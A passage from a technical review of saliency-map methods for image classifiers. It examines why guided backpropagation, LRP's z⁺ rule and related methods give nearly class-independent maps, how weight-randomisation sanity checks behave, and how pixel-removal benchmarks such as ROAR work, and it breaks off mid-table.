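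They also altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make VGG-16 classify it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet pictures stayed almost the same. This is good evidence against those two methods, since an explanation of "panda" should not also serve as an explanation of "busby". It is weaker evidence for the gradient, because the alteration changed the masks as well as the selected class, and the gradient can jump when a few ReLUs switch even if the prediction stays the same. A random alteration of equal size that did not change the prediction would have shown how much of the gradient map's change was due to the class.

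Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class on 200 ImageNet photographs. They used the structural similarity index, which compares brightness, contrast and local patterns and equals 1 for identical images. Scores were very close to 1 for methods whose reversed pass converges towards a single direction, such as guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad and PatternAttribution. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

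They then extended the idea of a random mixture by feeding pairs of random vectors, with both positive and negative entries, into the top of the reversed pass instead of selecting a class. Of the modified rules tested, only DeepLIFT and one version of LRP that is equivalent to gradient times input kept the two signals clearly distinct. For nearly all the others, the two signals had a final cosine similarity of at least 0.99.

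In *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) correlated the maps for the classes in which the network had the most and least confidence. Guided backpropagation did worst of the seven methods compared, and the gradient was somewhere in the middle. Khakzar and colleagues' comparison of the highest- and lowest-scoring classes, described earlier, gave a similar ordering.

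| Study | Selectors compared | Measure | Guided backpropagation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahendran and Vedaldi | Strongest neuron, random neuron, mixture | By eye | Barely changes | Barely changes |
| Nie and colleagues | Two random classes | Distance | Small | Much larger |
| Sixt and colleagues | Correct and random class | Structural similarity | Close to 1 | Within 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Khakzar and colleagues | Highest and lowest class | Rank correlation of edges | 0.99 | 0.44 |
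| Li and colleagues | Most and least confident class | Correlation | Worst of seven | In between |

Everyone who has tested guided backpropagation this way, using several networks and four different measures, has found that it gives much the same picture for different neurons. This result is about as firm as any in this literature, and it agrees with the theorem that guided backpropagation recovers the image in a random network.

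### The disagreement over the gradient

Mahendran and Vedaldi found in 2016 that the gradient's picture depends very weakly on the chosen class neuron, while Nie and colleagues later found that it changes greatly. Nie and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy, and they cite the 2016 paper as an earlier observation that the gradient is sensitive to the class, although that paper reports the opposite.

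Some of the conflict may come from what the two groups compared. A person looking at two speckled maps mostly notices where the speckle is, whereas a distance compares the maps pixel by pixel. Suppose an image has four pixels, the first two of which lie on the object, and the gradients for two classes are (5, −4, 0.2, −0.1) and (4, 5, −0.1, −0.2). Both maps are strongest on the object, and their absolute values have a cosine similarity of about 0.98, so the gradient looks insensitive to the class by eye. But with the signs included, the cosine similarity is exactly 0, so the gradient appears very sensitive to the class when measured by distance.

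On this account, both groups were right, because the masks determine roughly where the gradient is large and the class determines the pattern of signs within that region. The account also fits the segmentation test, which discarded the signs, and the intermediate scores from Sixt and colleagues, who say that gradient maps usually sum the absolute values of the colour channels.

Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) provide some direct support in *There and Back Again*. They measure class sensitivity by the rank correlation between the maps for the most and least likely classes. The gradient's result depended on whether they combined the channels by taking the maximum or the sum. They also say that their own method, NormGrad, is less class-selective than others because it counts positive and negative contributions alike, and they offer a variant that keeps only the positive ones. In an extreme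 case, the gradient might be (3, −1) for "dog" and (−3, 1) for "cat". Every change that helps one class would then hurt the other, but the original saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues would be the same for both because it takes absolute values.

A large distance also doesn't prove that a map reveals anything about the class. In Nie and colleagues' experiment, the gradient's distance was large in the untrained network too, whose outputs don't yet represent any class. A large distance in a trained network could therefore come from noise instead of class-specific evidence.

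*Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023) reports that gradient maps carry noise, apparently substantial, from a network's random initial weights. It reports that this noise grows with depth, is weaker in wide networks, and also affects integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. AlexNet has eight layers with weights and VGG-16 has 16, so noise alone might make VGG-16's maps for two classes look less alike than AlexNet's. One could allow for this by training the same network twice from different initial weights. If the maps for one class differ as much between the two networks as the maps for two classes do within one network, the distance between classes means little.

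The distance between two maps also depends on how a study scales them. If both maps have length 1 and their cosine similarity is c, the distance is √(2 − 2c), so it depends only on how well they align. If a study instead sets the brightest pixel of each map to 1, speckle spread over the whole image produces a much larger distance than a few bright pixels do. Part of the gradient's lead over guided backpropagation could then come from its extra speckle. Blank maps cause another problem, which *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) describes for deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP. For some photographs, the maps for two classes were practically the same, so the distance was near zero. For others, one class had a negative score and an entirely blank map, so the distance was large. Averaging these distances would suggest moderate sensitivity, although no map distinguished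 one class's evidence from another's.

None of this fully explains the 2016 result, in which Mahendran and Vedaldi displayed the gradient with its signs and even the mixture of all class neurons looked like the picture for a single one. The fine pattern may have changed but been too fuzzy for anyone to notice. Alternatively, the gradients of AlexNet's class scores may share a large common part. If this part accounts for 90% of the squared length of each gradient and the rest is unrelated from class to class, any two gradients will have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and a mixture will look much like either. The two explanations predict quite different correlations between signed maps, but none of these studies measured that correlation in AlexNet. For ResNet50 and VGG, the low random-logit scores in the pullback experiments support the first explanation, at least on average.

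### The layer where the map is made

Rebuffi and colleagues made maps at layers throughout their networks and found that features closer to the input are less sensitive to the class. They use this to explain why Grad-CAM fails at early layers. Grad-CAM stops its reversed pass at a convolutional layer, multiplies each feature map by its average gradient, adds up the maps and removes negative values. In early layers, any class information left in the gradient lies in how it varies from place to place, and averaging removes that variation.

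However, stopping at a late layer does not guarantee sensitivity. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested Grad-CAM and four related methods by making maps for a network's two most likely classes and measuring the overlap between their top 5% of pixels. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%, a far more lenient standard than the roughly 5% expected from two unrelated maps. Grad-CAM passed on DenseNet-201 but failed on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt-Large.

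Grad-CAM's success on DenseNet depended on the layer. Williamson and colleagues first used the last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels were active for a typical class. When they switched to the final normalisation layer, which is closer to the output and has more than 1,000 active channels, Grad-CAM and three of the other four methods failed. They infer that sparse layers separate the evidence for different classes. This is plausible, but results from two layers of one network are weak evidence for a general rule.

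Their standard is also debatable, because a network's two most likely classes are often closely related, such as two breeds of terrier, and most ImageNet photographs show one main object. The evidence for both breeds may be in the same dog's face, in which case a large overlap would be correct.

### Photographs with two objects

A photograph of a dog and a cat makes a fairer test, because the strongest evidence for each class should be in a different place. Sixt and colleagues think the problem went unnoticed for so long partly because the standard datasets have few such photographs. When a photograph has only one object, a method that ignores the class still highlights the right thing. They also point out that people can always blame an odd picture on the network, since nobody knows what the correct picture would be.

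In their own example, they used a version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions. They made maps from VGG-16 for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" and scaled both from 0 to 1. The L1 norm of the difference, which measures absolute differences, was 0.000371. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* compares maps for "bull mastiff" and "tiger cat". Three of its seven baselines gave practically the same map for both. SmoothGrad did better, but its map for "tiger cat" highlighted the dog as well as the cat.

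The paper treats this last result as a flaw, although it may be accurate. If evidence of a dog lowers the cat score, the gradient of the cat score is large on the dog, and its signs show that the dog reduces the score. A map without signs can't show this. A two-object test can therefore reveal a fault in a method that gives the same signed map for both classes, but a method should not be penalised for marking both animals.

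Tests of this kind on transformers are still mostly visual. *LibraGrad* (2024) uses photographs that contain both elephants and zebras to compare attribution methods on two image transformers, ViT-B and BEiT2-L. It presents this comparison only as pictures, and its numerical scores, for deletion and segmentation, don't measure how much a map changes with the class. The pullback experiments did measure the correlation between maps for different classes on one image transformer, PVT, and found that the plain gradient's maps were almost uncorrelated on average.

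### Removing what the classes have in common

Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that attributions do not look class-specific mainly because people explain one logit at a time. A network chooses between classes, so they compute attributions for several classes and compare them to find the regions that matter for one class in particular.

For the gradient, the mathematics supports this. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a pixel that raises all logits equally has no influence on the choice. Suppose the gradients over two pixels are (5, 1) for "dog" and (5, −1) for "cat". They would look nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.92, but their difference, (0, 2), shows that only the second pixel favours one class over the other. The similar pictures correctly showed what raises each score, but most users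 want to know why the network chose one class over the other.

CASE does something similar within Grad-CAM. It takes the gradient for the chosen class and removes the part that points along the average gradient of the three classes the network most often confuses with it. If the chosen class has the gradient (3, 1) and the average is (2, 0), the result is (0, 1). CASE was the only method that passed Williamson and colleagues' overlap test on all four networks, but a method that subtracts what competing classes share is bound to give them different maps. The test cannot show whether the remaining differences are the ones that matter for the network's decision.

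The case for comparing classes is weaker for guided backpropagation, because the backward ReLU is not linear and so the comparison is not known to estimate any quantity. Still, an earlier version of Walter and colleagues' *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps* applies the comparison to guided backpropagation. In its examples, the combined method separates a zebra from a bison and picks out features that distinguish a cougar from a lynx. The pictures therefore seem to contain some information about the class that is too faint to see without the comparison.

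Sixt and colleagues make a related objection to contrastive LRP, which subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen one. They found that its results look like the tiny difference between their cat and spaniel maps once rescaling makes it visible. In their view, subtraction doesn't solve the problem, because the reversed pass has lost most of the information about the class by the time it reaches the pixels.

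### Neurons inside the network

Almost all of these measurements compare classes, but DeconvNet was meant to explain hidden neurons. For hidden neurons, the main evidence under a fixed record is still Mahendran and Vedaldi's comparison in the last pooling layer of AlexNet. The pictures for different neurons barely differed there either, though they differed somewhat more than those for class neurons.

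In the first convolutional layer, the rules of all three methods guarantee that active neurons with different filters get different pictures. Each method sends a signal of 1 back through the selected neuron's ReLU and multiplies it by the neuron's filter, so the picture is the filter. Neuron selectivity is therefore complete in the first layer and nearly absent at the class scores. Zeiler and Fergus's best-known pictures, of dogs' faces, keyboards and grass, come from the fourth and fifth layers, and none of these studies measures how much selectivity remains at each layer in between.

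## Why the layers nearest the output lose their influence

If a picture hardly changes with the selected class, the reversed pass must have lost the selector between the network's output and the pixels. Sixt and colleagues explained this loss for one family of methods, which multiply the selector by one matrix per layer. Because these matrices have no negative entries, each multiplication makes different signals more alike. The weights of the last layers lose their influence on the picture in the same way, even though those layers decide the classification.

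### The z⁺ rule

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides the value of the chosen output among the neurons in the layer below. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons in the next layer down, and so on to the pixels. These shares are called relevance.

LRP comes with several rules for the division. The z⁺ rule counts only the inputs that push a neuron up. Suppose neuron j has relevance Rⱼ and receives the values hᵢ through the weights wᵢⱼ. Input i then gets

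Rⱼ · max(wᵢⱼhᵢ, 0) / Σₖ max(wₖⱼhₖ, 0)

from neuron j, and its total relevance is the sum of what it gets from all the neurons above.

Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 has three inputs that contribute 2, 2 and −3 to its value. The z⁺ rule gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A simpler rule, LRP-z, divides each contribution by their sum, which is 1, and gives 2, 2 and −3. In networks of linear layers, ReLU and max pooling without biases, LRP-z is the same as gradient times input. A third rule, LRP-αβ, calculates each input's share of the positive or negative total, then multiplies the positive shares by α and subtracts β times the negative ones, with α − β = 1. For α = 2 and β = 1, it gives 1, 1 and −1.

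With α = 1 and β = 0, LRP-αβ becomes the z⁺ rule. Deep Taylor decomposition, which derives its rules by approximating each neuron with a linear function, also uses this rule wherever a layer's inputs come from a ReLU. Excitation Backprop uses it too, treating the shares as probabilities. None of these methods needs a ReLU mask, because an inactive neuron contributes nothing to the layer above and so gets no relevance.

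In the small network computed by hand, the rule gives outputs A and B the same picture at the input (2, 1), apart from sign and brightness. The first hidden neuron makes the only positive contribution to each output, and that neuron's only positive contribution comes from x₁. All the relevance therefore ends up at x₁, so A's value of 1 gives (1, 0) and B's value of −5 gives (−5, 0). Neither picture shows the effect of the third hidden neuron, which makes B negative.

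### Products of non-negative matrices

For each layer, one can write the z⁺ fractions as a matrix with a column for each upper neuron and a row for each lower one. No entry is negative, and every column adds up to 1. The reversed pass multiplies the selector by a chain of these matrices. Sixt and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a long enough chain approaches a matrix of rank 1:

A₁A₂A₃ ⋯ → c γᵀ,

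where c is a column and γᵀ is a row. Multiplying this matrix by a selector u gives c times the single number γᵀu. The selector can therefore make the picture brighter or flip its sign, but the pattern is always c.

By the same reasoning, if the product of the lower layers' matrices is already close to cγᵀ, replacing a matrix above them changes only the number that multiplies c.

A two-neuron example shows how fast this can happen. Let every layer have the matrix

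[0.6 0.4; 0.4 0.6],

so that each neuron passes 60% of its relevance straight down and 40% to the neighbouring position. The table follows two selectors that have nothing in common.

| Layers passed | Selector (1, 0) | Selector (0, 1) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.923 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.997 |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) | 0.9999 |

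Each layer shrinks the difference between the two signals by a factor of five, and both approach (0.5, 0.5). The total relevance is 1 in every row, a property known in LRP as conservation. The example shows that a rule can conserve relevance perfectly even when its result barely depends on the selector.

The proof can be pictured geometrically. The columns of the first matrix are arrows in the positive quadrant, and together they span a cone. Multiplying by a second non-negative matrix produces non-negative combinations of these arrows, so the new arrows lie inside the old cone. The cone therefore never widens, and the theorem's conditions ensure that it keeps shrinking until only one direction is left.

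The matrices must converge to a finite limit. No column of the limit may be zero, and no two columns may be perpendicular. Columns without negative entries are perpendicular only if no row is non-zero in both, which means that the two neurons draw on entirely separate inputs. The identity matrix is the extreme case because it sends each signal straight down, so the signals never mix, however many layers there are.

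Fully connected layers meet the conditions, according to Sixt and colleagues, but convolutions are less straightforward. Filters of 1 by 1 pixel never mix positions, so signals converge only within each position. Filters of 3 by 3 pixels overlap and do mix positions, though more slowly than a fully connected layer. Until the positions have mixed, the selector can still affect how bright one region is relative to another, even when it no longer affects the detail within each region.

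The theorem concerns an infinite chain, and VGG-16 has only 16 layers with weights. To test whether 16 layers are enough, Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the same widths as VGG-16's layers. When the matrices were non-negative, the columns of their product converged exponentially fast to a single direction, even when half of the matrices' entries were zero. After seven multiplications, the columns pointed in the same direction to within the computer's rounding error.

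### Guided backpropagation and PatternNet

The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, whose matrices are transposed weights and include negative entries. Its signal stays non-negative only because the backward ReLU removes negative values after each multiplication. Since that step is not linear, no fixed chain of matrices describes the backward pass for every selector. Sixt and colleagues do not prove convergence for guided backpropagation and refer to Nie and colleagues' analysis of random networks. The earlier calculation for random weights makes convergence plausible but does not prove it for trained networks.

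PatternNet converges for another reason. Computing a pattern involves multiplying the neuron's weights by the covariance matrix of its inputs, which turns the weight vector towards the direction in which the inputs vary most. Suppose x₁ has variance 9, x₂ has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Neurons with the perpendicular weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) then have the patterns (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1), whose cosine similarity is 0.98.

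In almost every layer of a trained VGG-16, the strongest direction of the pattern matrix was more than six times as strong as the next. Multiplying such matrices together soon leaves only one direction. Sixt and colleagues remark that this may even suit PatternNet, which is meant to recover the signal in the data. But if the recovered signal is the same for every neuron, it can't explain any particular neuron.

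PatternAttribution multiplies patterns and weights entry by entry, and no one has proved that it must converge. Sixt and colleagues found that this product has a more dominant leading direction than the weights alone, and that these directions line up better between some consecutive layers. They based this on a single set of patterns for one network.

### Why DeepLIFT and the gradient keep the selector

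Negative entries can prevent convergence. Changing one sign in the example gives [0.6 −0.4; 0.4 0.6], which turns both signals by the same angle, so they stay perpendicular however many layers they pass through.

Negative entries do not always prevent convergence, however. With the matrix [2 −1; −1 2], the cosine similarity of the two signals is −0.8 after one layer and −0.976 after two, so one picture approaches the negative of the other. Sixt and colleagues state that the gradient does not converge. That is true of the networks they measured, but no theorem rules out convergence for every network.

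DeepLIFT compares the network's activity on the input with its activity on a reference input, such as a black image, and passes finite differences back through the layers instead of derivatives. In the earlier example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with an input of 2 and a reference of 0, it gives x a score of 1, as integrated gradients do.

DeepLIFT also keeps positive and negative relevance in separate streams, but its rule for linear layers prevents convergence by letting the streams mix. Negative relevance that passes through a negative weight becomes positive. Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the mixing. Each stream then had its own chain of matrices, and the altered method converged as the theorem predicts. This is unusually direct evidence about the cause, because they changed only one step of the method.

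### How quickly trained networks converge

To measure convergence, Sixt and colleagues kept the trained weights fixed and sent pairs of random vectors backward from the top of the network. They did this five times for each of 200 images and recorded the cosine similarity of the two signals at every layer. They tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers.

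| Method | What happened to the two signals |
|---|---|
| LRP with the z⁺ rule | Among the fastest to converge; median similarity above 0.999999 even in the small network |
| PatternNet | Among the fastest to converge |
| DeepLIFT without mixing | Among the fastest, but with numerical errors in ResNet-50's early layers |
| PatternAttribution | Slower, but still exponential |
| Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad | Similarity of at least 0.99 |
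| LRP-αβ with α = 2, β = 1 | Converged |
| LRP-αβ with α = 5, β = 4 | Considerable convergence on ResNet-50, less on VGG-16 |
| LRP-z, DeepLIFT | Did not converge |

The results for LRP-αβ show that a small amount of negative relevance is not enough to prevent convergence. Raising α to 5 and β to 4 reduced convergence on VGG-16, but it also made the maps noisier.

In convolutional layers, the measurement compares the two signals separately at each position. A similarity of 0.99 therefore means that the selector barely affects the detail at that position, but the selector could still change which positions are bright. The comparison between the correct class and a random one is better evidence about whole maps, and the converging methods gave nearly identical results there too.

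Convergence matters less for some uses. Sixt and colleagues give the example of brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, where local, low-level features are enough to predict the disease and the image contains no evidence for a competing class. A map that shows only what the early layers respond to may still be useful there. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, such a map could not show which animal supports which class score.

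### Contrastive and mixed rules

Researchers noticed that the z⁺ rule is insensitive to the class before anyone identified the cause, and they proposed several fixes. One is contrastive LRP, the subtraction of maps described earlier.

In the two-neuron example, subtracting the signals after three layers gives (0.008, −0.008), which rescales to (1, −1) and distinguishes the selectors. But the difference has passed through the same matrices as the signals. In a wider network, those matrices usually shrink most differences faster than the rest, so after enough layers the subtraction tends to leave the same pattern, the one that shrinks most slowly, whichever classes one compares.

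Contrastive Excitation Backprop makes its change earlier, in the final layer only. There it computes the z⁺ fractions a second time with the signs of all the weights reversed, and subtracts these from the original fractions. The resulting matrix has negative entries, so the choice of class affects the map more. The layers below still use the z⁺ rule, however, and Sixt and colleagues expect the maps to become insensitive to the class again in a network with more fully connected layers.

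Mixed rules use LRP-z in the fully connected layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional ones. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers, and with this mixture, randomising the weights does change its maps. But the change is mostly in the brightness of whole regions, because convergence begins as soon as the signal enters the convolutional layers. ResNet-50 benefits less because it has only one fully connected layer, and the averaging step beneath it sends the same signal to all 49 positions of the last feature maps. The 3-by-3 filters below soon mix these positions.

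SplitLRP, a newer method, could lose the selector in the same way as the z⁺ rule. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) uses the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b to split a trained ReLU network into two networks, g and h, whose weights are all non-negative and whose outputs differ by exactly the original output. SplitLRP applies LRP to this pair, so its reversed pass multiplies non-negative matrices.

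Of the VGG-16 methods in the main comparison, SplitLRP produced the maps that were most stable under small changes to the input. Stability is usually desirable, but a map that ignored the selector would also tend to be stable.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers and checked whether the map changed. A map that stays the same can't be explaining what the network learned.

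In the main version of the test, they randomised the weights in the layer nearest the output, then those in the next layer as well, and so on down to the input, making a new map at each stage. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 stages. In another version, they randomised one layer or block at a time and kept the trained weights everywhere else. They compared the maps by eye and with measures such as structural similarity and rank correlation.

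In another test, they shuffled the labels of a training set, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Only the second network had learned a real relationship between images and classes.

Guided backpropagation did badly when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights. An early version of their paper reported that the method's map did not change at all, even when every layer was random. Sixt and colleagues got different maps and confirmed a bug in the code, which had kept the maps identical when the randomisation reached the early layers. Adebayo and colleagues have since corrected the claim, and now report that randomising the higher layers leaves the map unchanged but randomising the lower ones distorts it. The map from a fully random network still looks much like the input image.

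The corrected result fits the other evidence better than the original. In the partly trained VGG-16 networks described earlier, the early layers also determined most of the picture.

Sixt and colleagues ran the test on more methods. In VGG-16, randomising the last layers barely changed the maps from LRP with the z⁺ rule, deep Taylor decomposition, PatternAttribution, DeconvNet and RectGrad. Randomising the final layer sometimes flipped the sign of a map, as expected if that layer controls only the number in front of c. They therefore compared the original map with both the new map and its inverted version, and kept the higher similarity. DeepLIFT's map did change, and *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found DeepLIFT sensitive to randomised weights.

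Sarpong and Commey credit the 2018 paper with showing that both guided backpropagation and deconvolution fail, but deconvolution was not among the methods that paper describes. They are right that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. A map of random numbers generated from the network's weights would pass the test, because it would change completely with every new set of weights, but it would explain nothing.

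### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a good method fail a sanity check. A trained network should respond to a handwritten digit, and a random one may too, because the picture contains nothing else. Similar maps for the two networks could then both be correct.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the trained network should ignore part of the image. In one, they placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from a fixed group of five classes, which included espresso but not baboon. A ResNet18 trained on this task reached an accuracy of about 77%. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso in the trained network, but both photographs in a random network. The gradient behaved similarly, so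 they see no reason to prefer it to guided backpropagation on the basis of this test.

This is good evidence that guided backpropagation depends on what a network has learned, but it does not show that the last layers matter. The experiment compared whole networks, and training may have made the convolutional layers themselves respond less to baboons. A test of the last layers would keep the convolutional layers as they are and randomise only the final layer. If the espresso still stood out, the corrected claim of Adebayo and colleagues would hold for this task too.

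A group that includes LRP's developers objects to the way the test measures similarity. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that noise can lower the score. One factor in structural similarity depends on how strongly two patches vary together. For two unrelated noise maps, this factor falls to

C / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C),

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the patches and C is a small constant. With pixel values between 0 and 1, C is usually 0.0009. If both variances are 0.01, the factor is only about 0.04. Pure noise would therefore pass almost perfectly, and a speckled gradient map has an advantage over a smooth one.

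Their other objection is that a correct map should sometimes stay similar. If the trained lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so the lake should stay blank on the map. Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, and random weights connect both groups to a neuron above. If the stronger group pushes that neuron up, Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of pushing it up as much. This limit rises with the size of the weaker group, reaching 25% when that group has 100 times as many neurons as the stronger one.

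Skip connections also help keep attribution maps similar after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of ResNet-34, much of the signal bypassed that layer, so the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals. The LRP map barely changed, which was appropriate because the output had not changed much either.

These arguments justify some similarity between the explanations before and after the final layer is randomised, but not near-identity. That layer determines which features count for or against each class, and in a ResNet no skip connection bypasses it. The lake should stay blank, but the remaining features should get different scores, often with different signs. Binder and colleagues accept that randomising the weights should change an explanation, but they recommend using the test only to detect whether there is any effect,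 not to rank the methods that pass. They also warn against comparing the absolute values of scores, because Sundararajan and Taly found in a 2018 note that integrated gradients passed when the comparison kept the signs.

### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test with two revised versions in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Both avoid randomising layers from the top down, so trained lower layers can't keep sending the same features upwards.

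The smooth version averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of each image before measuring similarity. As Binder and colleagues predicted, this made the gradient and SmoothGrad look worse, while guided backpropagation barely changed. But the largest gap in similarity between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If averaging removed most of the noise, then noise accounts for roughly a tenth of the gap.

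The efficient version compares the entropy of the two maps rather than their individual pixels. Entropy is higher when a map's attribution scores are spread more evenly over many different values. A method's test score is the relative increase in entropy after every layer has been randomized, so a rise from 4 to 5 gives 0.25, and a higher score is better. On this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original result.

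That reversal is less favourable to guided backpropagation than it appears. A random network copies more of the background than a trained one, which may be enough to raise the entropy of the picture. The gradient is noisy in both networks, so its entropy can rise less. Entropy also doesn't depend on where the values are in a map, so if a map moved entirely from a dog to a cat but kept the same set of values, the test score would be zero. Because this version of the test randomises the whole network at once, it can't show whether the last layers have any influence.

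Hedström and colleagues also evaluated the tests themselves by checking whether their results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 in different settings, and the revised versions scored between 0.53 and 0.74. The revisions usually did better, but many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Every attribution method's output changed at least somewhat when the weights were randomized, so all the methods passed when the test was treated as yes-or-no.

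The dispute therefore overturns the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the trained network, and it makes rankings based on the original test unreliable. The narrower claim about the last layers still stands. Its strongest support comes from sending random vectors backwards through an unchanged network, which involves neither random weights nor structural similarity. Noise isn't a problem either, because the reversed pass is deterministic. If two different selectors give the same direction, the pass has lost the difference between them. Low similarity is less informative, since a method can respond strongly to the selector and still give a map that no one can interpret.

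### Transformers

Attention layers also produce non-negative matrices. Each token's attention weights add up to 1 and determine how much it takes from every other token. Attention rollout multiplies these matrices across layers to estimate how much each input contributes to each position at the top. The result is therefore subject to the same kind of convergence as the product under the z⁺ rule.

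*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) reports that a trained transformer has a nearly rank-1 product at an intermediate depth. The paper tracks the Dobrushin coefficient, which limits how much of the difference between two signals can survive. The matrix [0.6 0.4; 0.4 0.6] has a coefficient of 0.2, the factor by which the difference shrank at each layer. Once the product is nearly rank 1, rollout ranks the inputs almost the same way for every position at the top.

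Relevance propagation in transformers usually works differently. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP, a version with special rules for attention. Its rule for linear layers follows from a local linear approximation and keeps negative contributions, so the theorem about non-negative matrices does not apply. AttnLRP also conserves relevance from layer to layer, but the two-neuron example shows that conservation alone would not preserve the selector.

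Some recent tests bear on the question indirectly. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomised the layers of two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16. Most maps changed a great deal, including those from the gradient and Grad-CAM, but the comparison did not include relevance propagation (LRP). *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) does use LRP. It fine-tunes 200 copies of a language model with different random seeds and compares the explanations from copies that are equally accurate and agree on the label. This measures how much explanations vary between such copies, not whether they depend on the last layers. Sending pairs of random vectors through AttnLRP's reversed pass would test that dependence directly, without retraining or randomising the model.

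## Tests of whether the highlighted pixels matter to the output

A picture that barely depends on the selected neuron could still mark the pixels the network relies on. Researchers have tested this by removing the highlighted pixels, with and without retraining the network, and by building scenes where they know what should matter.

### Removing regions in order of score

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, ran an earlier version of the degradation test that Kindermans and colleagues used for PatternAttribution. They ranked squares of 9 by 9 pixels by their scores in a map and replaced them with random pixel values one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. If f(x₀) is the original class score and f(xₖ) the score after k replacements, a map's result is the average drop,

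(1/(L + 1)) · Σₖ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], with k running from 0 to L,

averaged again over all images. Suppose one map's order takes the class score from 10 to 7 and then 5, while another's takes it from 10 to 9 and then 5. The average drops are about 2.7 and 2, so the map that found the important square sooner wins.

Samek and colleagues replaced 100 squares, about 16% of the image, in 5,040 images from each of three collections: ImageNet and the scene collections SUN397 and MIT Places. They used a variant of AlexNet for ImageNet and a network trained on MIT Places for both scene collections. DeconvNet came second on all three, behind LRP and clearly ahead of a random order. The gradient came third, and on SUN397 it did worse than the random order. They did not test guided backpropagation, and they published the scores only as curves.

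They argue that the gradient describes the effects of small changes, not which regions make the image look like a car now. All five had helped develop LRP, but that is no reason to doubt that DeconvNet outperformed the gradient.

The result shows that this test depends little on neuron selectivity. Sixt and colleagues found that DeconvNet and one of the LRP rules tested here (α = 2, β = 1) kept almost no information about which neuron was selected, yet both beat the gradient on this test. The test uses maps for the predicted class only, so it can't penalise a method for giving every other class the same map. It also didn't compare the methods with an edge detector, so DeconvNet may have beaten the random order just by finding outlines.

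The main weakness of removing pixels is that it creates images unlike any the network saw in training. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, which cut the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still in the images, but the original network could not use it.

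Samek and colleagues removed far less of each image, and their random order had the same problem. Comparing against a random order doesn't fully correct for it, because a square of noise on an object may disrupt a network's output more than the same square in the sky. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) recommends replacing a region with the pixels of a paired source image, which keeps the result realistic, but ordinary photographs have no such pair.

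### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as the remedy, in a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They made a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, trained a new network from scratch on the altered images and measured its accuracy. Lower accuracy means that the replaced pixels held more useful information, and so that the map was better.

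They first tested retraining on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed inputs in the order given by the worst possible ranking, which puts those four last. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 useless inputs had been removed.

For the main experiments, they trained five ResNet-50 networks for each setting on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes). They did not test DeconvNet. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet in per cent and includes results from a reverse test in which they kept only the highest-scoring pixels.

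| Ranking | Top 10% removed (lower is better) | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
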